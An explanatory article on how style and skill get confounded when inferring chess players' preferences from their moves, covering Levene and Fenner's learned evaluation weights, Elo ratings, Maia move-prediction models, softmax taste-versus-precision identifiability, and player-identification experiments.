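# Separating style from skill when inferring what an agent is like from its behaviour

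## What are style and strength, and why do both show in the same move?

An agent's actions depend both on what it tends to choose and on how well it can choose. Competence is how well an agent's actions serve its aims. People call it strength in games and skill in other tasks. Style is a stable tendency, not explained by competence, to choose some actions over others. An observer who sees only the actions must infer both from them, and can mistake ability for preference or the reverse. Economists face this problem when they infer a person's appetite for risk from choices between gambles, as do evaluators when they judge an AI system by its behaviour.

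Much of the experimental work uses chess. McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, chose it for their study of human decisions because computers already outplay every human, websites record each decision in minute detail, and players range from beginners to world champions. People played over a billion games online in 2019. Chess also has a measure of ability based only on the results of games, not the moves.

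### Learning two champions from their games

Levene and Fenner (2009) encountered the problem early, in *A Methodology for Learning Players' Styles from Game Records*. They wanted a computer to learn how the former world chess champions Garry Kasparov and Vladimir Kramnik each play, then identify which of them had the white pieces in a game between them. The computer could use only the moves, not the date, the result or the name of the opening.

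Their starting point was the evaluation function, the part of a chess program that puts a number on a position. Theirs was a weighted sum:

V(s) = w₁v₁(s) + w₂v₂(s) + … + w₁₄₀v₁₄₀(s)

Here s is the position, vᵢ(s) is the value of feature i there, in hundredths of a pawn, and wᵢ is the weight on that feature. The first of the 140 features is material, the balance of pieces on the board. Others include having both bishops, having a castled king, the occupation of nine blocks of squares, and 112 arrangements of neighbouring pawns. All weights start at 1, and the weight on material stays at 1 so that the others are relative to it. The method rests on the assumption that the weights are the style, so if two players look at the same board, the one who puts more weight on the bishop pair will more often play to keep it.

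A logistic curve then turns the value into a probability of winning:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.01V))

An even position gives 50%, and an extra pawn (V = 100) gives 73%.

The weights come from temporal-difference learning, a technique that adjusts a prediction towards a later prediction of the same thing. The program takes a position from one of Kasparov's games, with Kasparov to move, and computes the probability of winning, y. It replays Kasparov's move and the opponent's reply and computes the probability again, z. If z is higher than y, the position has turned out better than the weights implied, and the program raises the weight of each feature that counted in Kasparov's favour:

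change in wᵢ = η (z − y) y(1 − y) vᵢ(s)

The learning rate η starts at 0.01. Suppose y is 0.5, z is 0.6 and the bishop pair is worth 20 hundredths of a pawn. The bishop pair's weight then rises by 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.25 × 20, or 0.005. A single move barely changes the weight, but the changes add up because Levene and Fenner trained on moves 5 to 35 of 1,000 randomly chosen games by each player.

Earlier researchers had used this kind of learning to make programs play better, and Levene and Fenner remark that training a program on the games of someone as strong as Kasparov would probably improve its play too. So from the start, a single set of weights had to capture both what makes a chess move good and what Kasparov prefers.

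The test used 123 games between the two champions and only moves 25 to 35, where they expected style to show most clearly and opening preparation to matter less. For each game, they added up how far the predicted probability jumped from one turn to the next, once with Kasparov's weights and once with Kramnik's, and counted the smaller total as the better fit. Kasparov's weights fit better in 64.2% of games when seen from his side of the board, and Kramnik's fit better in 60.8% when seen from his. Both figures are averages over windows that start anywhere from move 25 to move 35.

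Guessing would give 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.045 on 123 games, so the method did better than chance, but not by much. Levene and Fenner say they chose this stretch of moves to optimise the results, which inflates the figures if they tried others. Neither the training nor the test measures how often the program would have chosen Kasparov's actual move with these weights.

Kasparov's learned weights were higher for the squares around Black's castled king, while Kramnik's were higher for the bishop pair and the squares around White's castled king. This fits the usual picture of Kasparov as an attacker and Kramnik as a careful manoeuvrer, but a reader who knows their reputations could probably interpret most such lists to match.

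The method then failed on Veselin Topalov, another former world champion. In games between Kasparov and Topalov, the hit ratio was 0.645 from Kasparov's side and 0.283 from Topalov's. Kasparov's weights therefore fitted Topalov's play better than Topalov's own weights did in about 72% of the games, a higher share than for Kasparov's own play. In games with Kramnik, Topalov's hit ratio was 0.405. The training probably caused the failure, because weights with larger errors everywhere tend to lose the comparison, whoever is playing. The average errors of Kasparov's and Kramnik's weights differed by less than 0.1%, whereas Topalov's differed from both by more than 7% and got worse as training went on.

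Levene and Fenner thought that 1,000 games might have been too few for Topalov. They also accepted an objection from the grandmaster Pablo San Segundo that their features were probably too low-level. All strong players try to put their pieces on good squares and keep a sound combination of them. In the paper's words, "strong players will normally play strong moves in any position". San Segundo also warned against treating openings as a guide to style, since a player may choose one to suit the opponent or the state of the tournament.

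The objection applies to more than the choice of features. If both champions find a good move in most positions, most of what a program can learn from their games is how to find good moves. It can learn what is distinctive about Kasparov only from positions with several good moves.

Levene and Fenner accepted the point. They hoped that many more features might help (Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, had about 8,000), or else features for whether a player is "tactical" or "positional", which they did not know how to define. One idea was to start from the observation that tactical ability requires strong calculation. But calculating well is a skill, so a high score on such a feature would not show whether a player enjoys complications or is just good at them.

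### Ratings and engine evaluations

San Segundo's "strong" applies to players and to moves, and chess has a separate yardstick for each.

For players it is the rating, a number estimated from results against other players; a higher number predicts more wins. The standard system comes from the physicist Arpad Elo. Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, describes it as a scale on which differences in rating convert into probabilities of scoring. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, as Berg explains in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, and the expected score of player A against player B, with a draw counting as half a point, is

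E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A player rated 200 points above an opponent should therefore score about 76% of the available points. After a game, a player's rating changes by a constant, K, times the difference between the actual and expected scores. The world chess federation, FIDE (2023), sets K at 40 for newcomers, 20 for most players below 2,400 and 10 for anyone who has reached 2,400. A player with a K of 20 who beats an opponent rated 200 points higher had an expected score of 0.24, and so gains about 15 points.

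Human chess ratings run from roughly 500 for weak players to 3,000 for the strongest, according to *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), though the numbers differ between federations and websites. The rating formula uses only results, so a player who wins long endgames can have the same rating as one who wins by early attacks.

For moves, the measure of strength is the engine evaluation, a chess program's estimate of how good a position or move is. Engines such as Stockfish, which most people consider the strongest, give it in pawns or centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). A move's centipawn loss is the gap between its evaluation and that of the engine's best move. *Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) uses a published formula to convert centipawns into winning chances. An extra pawn gives 59% by that formula, compared with 73% on Levene and Fenner's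 steeper curve. The evaluation also depends on how far ahead the engine searches, so whether a move counts as a mistake can vary between engines, or between settings of the same engine.

### Predicting the move a person will play

More recent work has largely dropped hand-made features in favour of move-prediction models. These models, nowadays neural networks trained on many human games, give the probability of each move a human might play in a position. McIlroy-Young and colleagues built an early one, Maia, to predict which move a human at a given level will make, whereas engine builders try to find the move a player should make.

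Predicting a person's move and finding a good move often give the same answer. McIlroy-Young and colleagues limited Stockfish to 15 search depths and tested how well each version predicted the moves of players in nine rating bands. Stronger versions generally predicted human moves better than weaker ones in almost every band, including those of fairly weak players, so weakening the engine did not make it play more like a weak human. Many of the moves amateurs play are good ones, and a program that finds good moves will match those whether or not it captures anything particular to amateurs.

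Maia improved on this with nine separate networks, one for each rating band, each predicting best near its own band. Its successors use a single rating-conditioned base model, which takes the players' ratings as input along with the position and predicts what is typical at that level. According to *Playing Dumb* (2026), Maia-2 sorts ratings into 11 categories and learns a list of numbers for each. Monroe and colleagues' Maia-3 instead blends two learned lists, one for a rating of 0 and one for a rating of 5,000. A player rated 1,500 gets 70% of the first and 30% of the second.

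Researchers score these models in two ways. Top-1 accuracy is the share of positions in which the model's most probable move is the one played. Maia-3 reaches 57.1% on a test set of online blitz games, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the move played, averaged over positions. It is a measure of prediction error, so it is lower when the model gave higher probability to the moves played.

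NLL captures differences that top-1 accuracy misses. Suppose a player retreats a bishop, and one model had given that move 30% and another move 35%, while a second model had given the retreat only 1%. Top-1 accuracy counts both predictions as wrong, but the first model's NLL on that move is 1.2 and the second's is 4.6. This matters for studying style because a player's preferences can shift the probabilities without changing which move is most likely. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, added information about individual players to a model of online blitz games at ratings above 3,000. This lowered NLL by a further 1.8% and raised top-1 accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

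That information is stored as a player vector, a short list of numbers that is learned from a player's moves and represents the player in a model. It serves the same purpose as Levene and Fenner's 140 weights, except that nobody decides in advance what each number stands for. Carlson's vectors have 32 numbers and are added to a frozen Maia-3. Since Maia-3 is already given the rating, the hope is that the vector will hold only what the rating doesn't explain.

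One of the two methods in *Amadeus* (2026) gives each new player a vector of 128 numbers, copied from the base model's code for that player's rating, and then adjusts the numbers to fit the player's games. The vector therefore describes strength before it describes anything else. This does no harm when predicting moves, but it becomes a problem when someone reads the vector as a description of style. In that case, it is also worth measuring rating leakage, the extent to which a player's rating can be recovered from a vector meant to hold only style.

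### Style, identity, skill and performance

In a survey of players, arbiters and other chess experts, most of them at a university tournament in Bologna, Frisoni and colleagues defined playing style as "a recurrent pattern of preferences in move selection". Some champions have denied having a style, including Anatoly Karpov, who claimed to look only for the best move. Kasparov joked in reply that Karpov's style was to accept only positions without risks or doubts. A player can aim for the best move every time and still repeatedly steer games towards one kind of position, which is a style even if the player denies having one.

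Identity is who the player is. Frisoni and colleagues call it persona and distinguish it from style, since two grandmasters can belong to the same broad type and still be easy to tell apart. A habit, such as a favourite reply to one opening, can also identify a player without amounting to much of a style.

Strictly, Levene and Fenner's test was a test of identity, since the right answer was a name. Concluding that the computer had learned Kasparov's style requires a further argument that the weights had picked up his tendencies and nothing else that happened to distinguish the two sets of games. Modern player identification, the recognition of who played from the moves alone, is far more accurate, but drawing conclusions about style from it requires the same argument.

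Skill is lasting ability, while performance is one day's result. In a passage of his book reposted by the online chess site Lichess, Elo writes that players have good and bad days around an average level, with large deviations rarer than small ones. A rating estimates that average. In Berg's simple model, where everybody's performance varies equally, a player rated 2,500 performs between 2,229 and 3,049 about 95% of the time. A player rated 2,000 performs between 1,729 and 2,549, so the two ranges overlap by 320 points.

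Chess players summarise their result in a single event as a performance rating, the rating at which their expected score against those opponents would have equalled their actual score. Elo considered a ranking from one event unreliable, and a description of a player based on a handful of games is equally unreliable. Mistakes a player makes during one tired week reflect neither their style nor their usual strength, but a model with little other data will still fit them.

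### Two explanations for one move

Confounding occurs when a factor other than the one under study influences the observations, and the observer credits the wrong one. Suppose someone watches where a hundred drivers park and infers how much each minds walking. The drivers who cannot parallel park will use the half-empty lot a ten-minute walk away, and the observer will conclude that they like walking. Watching for another month does not help, because they will keep parking there.

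A chess player who keeps exchanging pieces may like simple positions, or may have learned that complicated ones end badly. A single move can be ambiguous in the same way. In a given position, an engine might score three moves at +0.5, +0.4 and −2.0 pawns, the last being a knight sacrifice for an attack that doesn't quite work. A grandmaster's strength shows in almost never playing the third move. The first two are nearly equal, so if the grandmaster leans the same way across hundreds of such choices, that preference is style. When a club player sacrifices the knight, the move could reflect a love of attack or a failure to see the defence. A formal model of choice has one term for what the player values and another for how reliably the player acts on it, and a single move is not enough to determine both.

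Carlson ran into a version of this when automatically labelling moves by type, such as checks and knight threats, and had to leave out sacrifices. Whether a player has really given up material or will win it back by force depends on how deeply one searches, and whether the attack is worth the material is a judgement call. So a sacrifice, which many people would name first as the mark of an attacking player, can't be identified from the position and the move alone.

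The effect of confusing style with strength depends on which players are compared. Kasparov and Kramnik were both world-class, so strength could do little to tell them apart. It led each to play many moves the other would also have played, which left few differences for the weights to capture. When players differ in strength, a model can tell them apart very well by ability alone, without having learned anything about their tastes.

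*On Move Pattern Trends in a Large Go Games Corpus* (2012) condenses all the moves in a sample of a Go player's games into one compact description, and uses it to make fairly reliable estimates of the player's strength, style and even active years. This is direct evidence that the same moves carry information about all three. The period is a confounder unrelated to ability, because a move that looks like personal style may have been popular with all players that decade.

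## Why does a model fitted to behaviour pick up ability?

Better players respond more strongly to differences in move quality, and the features that look like style often affect how good a move is. A model fitted to moves to learn style will therefore tend to learn ability too. The standard formula for imperfect choice shows the direction of the resulting error and how large it can be.

### The softmax choice model

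Economists call this formula the multinomial logit, and machine-learning researchers call it the softmax. Train (2010), in *Logit*, traces it to work by the psychologist Duncan Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak around 1960. If option i has value Vᵢ, the probability of choosing it is

P(i) = e^(Vᵢ) / (e^(V₁) + e^(V₂) + … + e^(Vₙ))

Many move-prediction models end with a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring option is the most likely, but worse ones keep some probability. The model that Carlson (2026) describes in *Elo-Disentangled Player-Style Embeddings for Human Chess via a Rating-Conditioned Residual Move Model* scores each candidate move and applies a softmax to the scores.

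With only two options, A and B, the odds of A over B are e^(V_A − V_B). The logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, is then just V_A − V_B. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, and log-odds of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) mean odds of 2 to 1. Suppose now that a chess player responds both to how good a move is and to what kind of move it is:

log-odds of A over B = k(q_A − q_B) + t(f_A − f_B)

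Here q is the quality of the move in pawns, and f is a stylistic feature, for example 1 for an attacking move and 0 for a quiet one. Choice precision, k, measures how strongly the player's choices depend on differences in value, and t is the player's taste for the feature.

Precision rises with rating. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) had the engine Rybka 3 evaluate up to 50 moves in each position from tournament games between players of nearly equal rating. They fitted a curve that converts each move's shortfall from the best move into a probability of being played. One of its parameters, s, is smaller when players discriminate more finely between moves, so 1/s serves the same purpose as k. In games from 2006 to 2009, s fell from 0.165 for players rated 1,600 to 0.078 for players rated 2,700. The share of moves that matched the engine's first choice rose from 42.9%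 to 56.3%.

Their curve differs from a plain softmax in that the penalty for an inferior move grows roughly with the square root of its shortfall. A move four pawns worse than the best therefore gets only about twice the penalty of a move one pawn worse. The straight-line version above is a simplification that keeps the arithmetic short.

### Two attackers, one weak and one strong

In this example, two players choose between one attacking move and one quiet move in each position. They have the same taste for attack, t = 0.69, which doubles the odds of the attacking move. The weak player has a precision of 1 and the strong player a precision of 5. This gap is wider than the roughly twofold one in Regan and Haworth's data, which makes the effect easier to see.

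When the two moves are equally good, the quality term is zero, so precision makes no difference. Both players have log-odds of attacking of 0.69, or odds of 2 to 1, and attack 67% of the time.

When the attack loses a pawn, the weak player's log-odds are −1 + 0.69 = −0.31. The odds are 0.74 to 1, so the weak player attacks 42% of the time. The strong player's log-odds are −5 + 0.69 = −4.31. The odds are about 1 to 74, so the strong player attacks 1.3% of the time.

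Averaged over these two positions, the weak player attacks 54.5% of the time and the strong player 34%. An observer who counts attacking moves would call the strong player less aggressive, although the two players have identical tastes.

When the attack gains a pawn, the order reverses. The weak player attacks 84.5% of the time (log-odds 1.69) and the strong player 99.7% (log-odds 5.69). An observer who saw only this position and the equal one would find the strong player more aggressive, attacking 83% of the time to the weak player's 76%.

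The sign of the error therefore depends on which positions the observer samples. Even a balanced sample does not remove the error. Over all three positions, the weak player attacks 64.5% of the time and the strong player 56%, because both start from 67% in the equal position, where the rate has twice as much room to fall as to rise. The two would look equally aggressive only if the attack were the better move in about 73% of the positions where a pawn separates the moves. An observer collecting games would hit that proportion only by luck, and the players influence it through the openings they choose.

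### The same taste, measured in pawns

In this example, taste is a fixed addition to the log-odds. It could also be a price: how much quality the player would give up to play an attacking move. Taste then has the same unit as quality, and precision multiplies both:

log-odds of A over B = k[(q_A − q_B) + τ(f_A − f_B)]

τ (tau) is taste, measured in pawns. If both players value an attack at 0.69 pawns, nothing changes for the weak player, whose precision is 1. In the equal position, the strong player's log-odds of attacking are now 5 × 0.69, or about 3.5, so they attack 97% of the time. When the attack costs a pawn, the log-odds are 5 × (0.69 − 1), or about −1.5, and the strong player still attacks 17.7% of the time.

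| Attack compared with the quiet move | Weak player | Strong player, taste fixed in log-odds | Strong player, taste fixed in pawns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs a pawn | 42% | 1.3% | 17.7% |
| Equally good | 67% | 67% | 97% |
| Gains a pawn | 84.5% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| Average of the top two rows | 54.5% | 34% | 57% |

The strong player now looks slightly more aggressive than the weak one on the two positions that had made the strong player look quieter. With taste fixed in log-odds, two players have the same style if they lean equally towards attack when the moves are equally good, whereas with taste fixed in pawns, they must be willing to give up the same number of pawns' worth of advantage for an attack.

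The two definitions conflict whenever two players differ in precision. If both attack 67% of the time in equal positions, they have the same taste in log-odds, but dividing the log-odds by precision gives a taste of 0.69 pawns for the weaker player and 0.14 for the stronger one.

Each definition goes with a plausible account of how people choose. In the first, a player estimates the worth of each move with some random error and plays whichever seems best. If the errors follow an extreme value distribution, this gives exactly the softmax formula, and smaller errors mean higher precision, k. With k = 1, the error in comparing two moves has a standard deviation of 1.8 pawns; with k = 5, it is 0.36. A player who values an attack at 0.69 pawns will act on that value more reliably as the errors shrink, which supports measuring taste in pawns. Taste might instead work through habit, so that attacking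 moves come to mind twice as readily however well the player calculates. A fixed addition to the log-odds would then describe taste better.

Economists use the same two units. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (Hess, 2026) gives the example of travellers choosing between routes. One can describe a traveller by how strongly an extra minute affects their choice, or by how much they would pay to save that minute. For a single traveller, these are the same model in different units, so they fit the data equally well.

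They become different models when the analyst holds one quantity constant across people. If every group of travellers is equally sensitive to time, groups that are more sensitive to cost must put a lower price on a minute. If the price of a minute is constant instead, those groups must also be more sensitive to time. Hess points out that assuming the two sensitivities are independent is no more neutral, because cost-sensitive people then put a lower price on a minute. In one standard version of the model, where the two sensitivities have equal spread, the correlation between the price of a minute and sensitivity to cost is −0.71 on a logarithmic scale.

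In chess, quality takes the place of money. If taste measured in log-odds is unrelated to precision, then taste measured in pawns is smaller for stronger players. So a player vector that doesn't leak rating in one unit can be clearly related to rating once converted to the other. Carlson's model rescales every player's vector to the same length and then multiplies it by a shared number. This gives every player the same overall amount of taste in log-odds, so players with higher precision have less taste when it is measured in pawns.

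A pawn is not a constant unit for human players either. Regan and Haworth found that average errors grew with the size of the advantage on the board, and that a logarithmic scale evened them out. On that scale, going from an even position to a pawn down counts as 0.69, while going from three pawns up to two pawns up counts as only 0.29. Regan, Biswas and Zhou, in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, found this effect much stronger in humans than in computers. The blog post *Daniel Kahneman, 1934-2024* (2024) reports the same pattern for amateurs rated near 1,400 and grandmasters near 2,600, and concludes that players perceive differences relative to the overall advantage. It also considers another explanation, that the engine's own values vary more in lopsided positions. Under either explanation, if a player who is already winning gives back a pawn to attack, a model that assigns pawns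 a fixed value would overstate that player's taste for attack.

### Fitted weights mix taste with precision

Suppose an analyst fits the model to each player separately, and both players value an attack at 0.69 pawns. The fitted weight on attack is 0.69 for the weak player and about 3.5 for the strong player. The strong player's weight is five times larger because that player acts on the same preference more consistently, not because they like attacking five times as much.

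This mixing comes from the formula itself, so more data will not remove it. The value of a move is a sum of features, each multiplied by how much the player cares about it (β), and precision (μ) multiplies the whole sum. As Bierlaire explains in *Derivation of the logit model*, choices determine only the products μβ. A precision of 5 and a concern for quality of 1 give the same choice probabilities as a precision of 1 and a concern for quality of 5, provided the other concerns are also multiplied by 5. Analysts usually set μ to 1 by convention and estimate the βs. *Multinomial logit*, a set of lecture slides from the Transport and Mobility Laboratory, notes that "not identifiable" does not mean "not existing". Precision has visible effects at the extremes, where zero precision makes every option equally likely and unlimited precision makes the player always pick the best one.

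Even k, the response to quality, is ambiguous. A player with a low k may be unable to tell good moves from bad, or may be able to tell but not care much, as in a casual game, and the choices look the same either way. An impossibility theorem for inferring goals extends this problem to agents whose aims the observer does not know at all.

The ratio of two weights can still be compared between players, because precision multiplies both weights and cancels. Dividing the weight on attack by the weight on quality gives 0.69 pawns for both players. The calculation needs a good measure of quality, though, and it becomes unstable for a player whose response to quality is close to zero.

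Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, warned marketing researchers that the unit of value in these models depends on the amount of noise in the choices. Many researchers have since tried to estimate precision and taste separately by letting both vary from person to person. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, argue that these attempts fail, and that any improvement in fit comes only from allowing more flexible patterns of variation.

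Precision makes all of a person's weights larger together, but shared tastes can produce the same pattern. *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (Hess and Train, 2017) illustrates this with people who buy energy-efficient appliances. Buyers who respond to rebates may also respond to cheap loans because they like any incentive, which raises the correlation between the two weights. Other buyers dislike borrowing and therefore prefer rebates, which lowers it. Differences in precision raise it again. If the researcher finds a correlation of 0.3, the choices don't show how much of it comes from each cause. Similarly, a chess player with large weights on attack, open lines and active pieces might be precise, or might simply like all three.

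Information from outside the choices can help separate precision from taste. Hess and Rose make exceptions for models that tie precision to something measurable about the person or the situation, and for models that draw on a separate measurement. They add that even a measured characteristic can also reflect differences in taste. In chess, a player's rating is an unusually good candidate for such a measure. Experiments on risk usually lack one, so noisy choices there can be mistaken for an attitude to risk.

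### When quality is missing or badly measured

Many models of style, including Levene and Fenner's, have no separate term for the quality of a move. Without one, any feature that tends to occur with good or bad moves partly serves as a proxy for quality.

The size of the error is easy to approximate. If attacking moves in the sample are better than quiet ones by an average of r pawns, a model without quality will give a fitted taste of roughly

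t + k × r

In the earlier example, with one equal position, one where the attack is a pawn worse, and taste fixed in log-odds, the attack is half a pawn worse on average, so r = −0.5. The formula gives 0.69 − 0.5 = 0.19 for the weak player and 0.69 − 2.5 = −1.81 for the strong one. The exact answers, from the attack rates of 54.5% and 34%, are 0.18 and −0.66. The approximation is good for the weak player. It gets the direction right for the strong player but exaggerates the size, because the probability of attacking can't fall much further once it is near zero. Under the model, the strong player would appear to have a dislike of attack that halves the odds of attacking, although their true taste doubles those odds.

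Because precision multiplies the error, the fitted taste depends on ability even when true taste does not. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and the omitted variable here is quality. Petrin and Train (2003), in *Omitted Product Attributes in Discrete Choice Models*, found the same bias in data on how households chose between cable, satellite and antenna television. Attractive services tend to cost more, so a model that omits what makes them attractive underestimates how much high prices put people off. When Petrin and Train corrected for the missing attributes, the estimated response to price rose substantially.

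Carlson says the main difficulty in learning chess style is that stronger players make better moves, so a naively trained player vector recovers mostly rating. An experiment in the same paper shows that leaving out move quality matters most for the strongest players. Carlson trained a model on a million decisions from online rapid games, once with Stockfish's evaluations of the candidate moves and once without. Both versions also had the predictions of Maia-2 and Maia-3. The evaluations lowered negative log-likelihood by only 0.0004 for players rated 900 to 1,200. The gain rose through every rating band and reached 0.085 for players above 2,800, where top-1 accuracy also rose by 3.9 percentage points. The highest band had only 788 test decisions, but the bands just below it had about 14,000 each and showed the same trend.

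This suggests that the Maia models already capture most of the differences in move quality that weaker players can see. Strong players also respond to differences that the models miss. A player vector added to a model without engine evaluations could therefore capture the most additional ability among the strongest players.

Adding an engine evaluation removes the bias only to the extent that the evaluation measures quality correctly. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, found that when researchers control for something they have measured imperfectly, part of its influence remains and appears as an effect of the other variables in the model. In their simulations, false findings were most common with large samples and moderately reliable measurements, at rates that sometimes approached 100%. A larger sample makes the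 remaining influence easier to detect but doesn't reduce it. Studies of chess style, which use millions of moves, are exposed to this error.

Regan and Haworth found that when Rybka gave two or more moves the same top value, players chose the one listed first significantly more often, to a similar degree in all their data sets. The players never saw the list, so its order could not have influenced them. Regan and Haworth suspected that the move listed first had often looked better at shallow search depths, and so also looked better to a human. They subtracted 0.03 pawns from the values of the later tied moves to compensate. A model with a taste term could have fitted this difference in apparent quality as a preference.

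Engine values can also be a poor guide to how well humans do from a position. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, studied 1,661 opening positions that are common on Lichess and that Stockfish rates within a tenth of a pawn of equality. Park measured how far White's score differed from expectation after adjusting for ratings, using two groups of games with no player accounts in common. The differences were typically about two percentage points, and those in one group predicted those in the other, even within the same family of openings. Park notes that the players who choose a line may be better at it than their ratings suggest, so the position itself may not be the cause.

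Even a departure this small can matter when precision is high. Near equality, two percentage points correspond to about 0.2 pawns, under the conversion in which an extra pawn means a 59% chance of winning. Suppose an engine scores an attacking move and a quiet move as equal, but the attack is 0.2 pawns better for human players. The weak attacker from the example will choose it 71% of the time and the strong one 84%. A model that uses the engine's scores would attribute the greater taste for attack to the strong player.

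### Where a strong player's taste can show

If taste adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, its effect on the strong player's moves almost disappears when the options differ much in quality. Without a taste for attack, the weak player would choose an attack that loses a pawn 27% of the time, and the strong player would choose it 0.7% of the time. Taste raises these rates to 42% and 1.3%. Measuring the strong player's increase well would take thousands of such positions. In the equal position, taste raises both players' rate of attacking from 50% to 67%.

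A rough measure of how much one choice reveals about taste is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of attacking. It is largest when the choice is most uncertain. For the strong player, it is 0.22 in the equal position and 0.013 when attacking loses a pawn, so a choice in the equal position reveals about 17 times as much. For the weak player, the two positions are almost equally informative.

San Segundo's objection to Levene and Fenner, that strong players normally play strong moves, follows from this arithmetic. According to *Four Data Science Curveballs*, a set of slides on chess data, two or more moves tie for best in only 8 to 10% of positions, or three or four choices in a 40-move game. Nearly equal moves add more choices, because at a precision of 5, taste can outweigh a difference of up to 0.14 pawns.

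Measuring taste in pawns changes this result. A player willing to give up 0.69 pawns for an attack stays willing as precision grows. In the limit, the player always attacks when doing so loses less than 0.69 pawns and never when it loses more. Such a player's taste shows in many positions where the moves are clearly unequal. The narrowing to near-ties therefore comes from defining taste in log-odds, and whether real players behave that way is an empirical question.

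Choices between nearly equal moves show a player's taste most clearly, but they are also where good players err most. *Complexity and Choice*, a study of hundreds of millions of decisions in chess endgames, finds that mistakes become more likely when the inferior moves resemble the best ones, even among highly experienced players.

The same study finds that players choose good moves less often, and bad moves more often, when those moves are hard to evaluate. A softmax with a single precision for every move cannot represent this. If attacks are harder to evaluate than quiet moves, players will miss some sound attacks and try some unsound ones, even if they have no preference for or against attacking. They will look cautious in a sample where most attacks are sound and reckless in one where most are unsound.

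## When a model recognises a player, is it recognising skill?

Skill accounts for only a small part of what a model recognises in a player. Identification systems can tell hundreds of chess players apart even when they are all about equally strong. The vectors these systems use also contain information about strength, but few researchers have measured how much.

### From moves to a player vector

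McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2021) borrowed the method in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* from speaker verification, where software decides whether two recordings are of the same voice. Their system represents each move as 34 grids of 8 × 8 squares, which describe the board before and after the move. Twenty-four of the grids mark where each type of piece stands, and the rest hold information such as castling rights. A neural network similar to Maia turns the grids into 320 numbers per move. A transformer, the kind of network used in today's language models, then turns the numbers for all of one player's moves in a game into a single vector of 512 numbers. The player vector is the average of that player's game vectors.

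During training, the program works through batches of 40 players with 20 games each. It compares each game's vector with the average vector of each of the 40 players and gives each pair a score, S, which is higher when the two vectors point in more similar directions. When it compares a game with its own player, it leaves that game out of the average. The error for the game is

loss = −S_own + log(e^(S₁) + e^(S₂) + … + e^(S₄₀))

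The loss is minus the logarithm of the softmax probability of naming the right player. With only two candidates, scored 3 for the right player and 1 for the other, that probability would be 88% and the loss 0.13. Training to reduce this loss pulls each player's games together and pushes them away from other players' games.

Learning any difference between players that persists from game to game lowers the loss, whether it is a love of gambits or a habit of leaving pieces undefended. The formula does not favour taste over ability.

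McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained the system on 63.7 million blitz games by 16,181 Lichess players with average ratings between 1,000 and 2,000. To identify a player, it computes a vector from 100 of their games, compares it with each candidate's vector, computed from 100 other games, and picks the closest. In the main test, the system had to identify 578 players, whose games were not in the training data, from among 2,844 candidates. It identified the right player 86% of the time without the first 15 moves of each game and 98% of the time with them. A random guess would be right once in 2,844 attempts.

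### Candidates of equal rating

To check whether the system relied on differences in skill, McIlroy-Young and colleagues repeated the test among players with similar ratings. They report 92.6% accuracy for a narrow range around 1900. This is higher than the 86% in the main test, but the task was easier because the system had to pick one player out of 500 rather than 2,844 (pool sizes are from their supplement). All the figures below exclude the first 15 moves.

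| Candidates | Number of candidates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rated 1500–1599 | 162 | 98.8% |
| Rated 1600–1699 | 297 | 97.6% |
| Rated 1700–1799 | 340 | 96.8% |
| Rated 1800–1899 | 487 | 92.6% |
| Rated 1900–1999 | 522 | 92.5% |
| Mixed ratings | 400 | 95.3% |
| Mixed ratings | 2,844 | 85.4% |
| Mixed ratings | 9,465 | 73.7% |
| Mixed ratings | 41,184 | 54.0% |

The fairest comparison is with the mixed pool of 400 players. If accuracy falls steadily with the logarithm of pool size, it would be about 94% for a mixed pool of 522. Accuracy for the 522 players rated 1900–1999 was 92.5%, with a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, while the pools of 297 and 340 had slightly higher accuracy than the mixed 400. The comparison is rough because the pools contain different people, but removing differences in rating seems to lower accuracy by a percentage point or two at most.

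Rating alone could not have produced these results. The nine 100-point bands between 1100 and 2000 contain 2,023 players, so a program given only each player's band would identify the right player about 0.4% of the time.

So the system does not need differences in overall skill to identify players, but the 512 numbers in each vector may still contain information about skill. Similarly, a photograph can be good enough to tell apart people of the same height and still show how tall they are. The test only makes skill useless for choosing among the candidates. To find out whether the vectors contain information about skill, someone would have to try to predict players' ratings from them, and McIlroy-Young and colleagues do not report doing so.

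Equal ratings also don't mean equal abilities. One player rated 1900 may be good at endgames and careless in sharp positions, while another is the reverse. The system could recognise each of them by their characteristic mistakes, which reflect skill rather than style. Players in the same 100-point rating band can also differ in overall strength, since one at the top should score 64% against one at the bottom.

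Some definitions of style include skill. *Chess Signatures of Play* (Turk and Polson, 2026) treats a player's style as a probability distribution over entire games. It describes a game by how complex each position was, how good each move was compared with the engine's best, and how many moves so far had matched the engine's first choice. Two players with the same tastes but different error rates therefore have different styles by definition. The description also leaves out the moves themselves, so a player's tastes show up only if they affect those measurements.

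### Openings identify players better than skill does

McIlroy-Young and colleagues took the first five moves of each game, counted them up and compared the totals. This very simple method identified 93% of the players among 2,844 candidates. Many players repeat the same openings for years, so this is mostly a test of memorised habits. When the method used moves 16 to 20 instead, its accuracy fell to about 24%.

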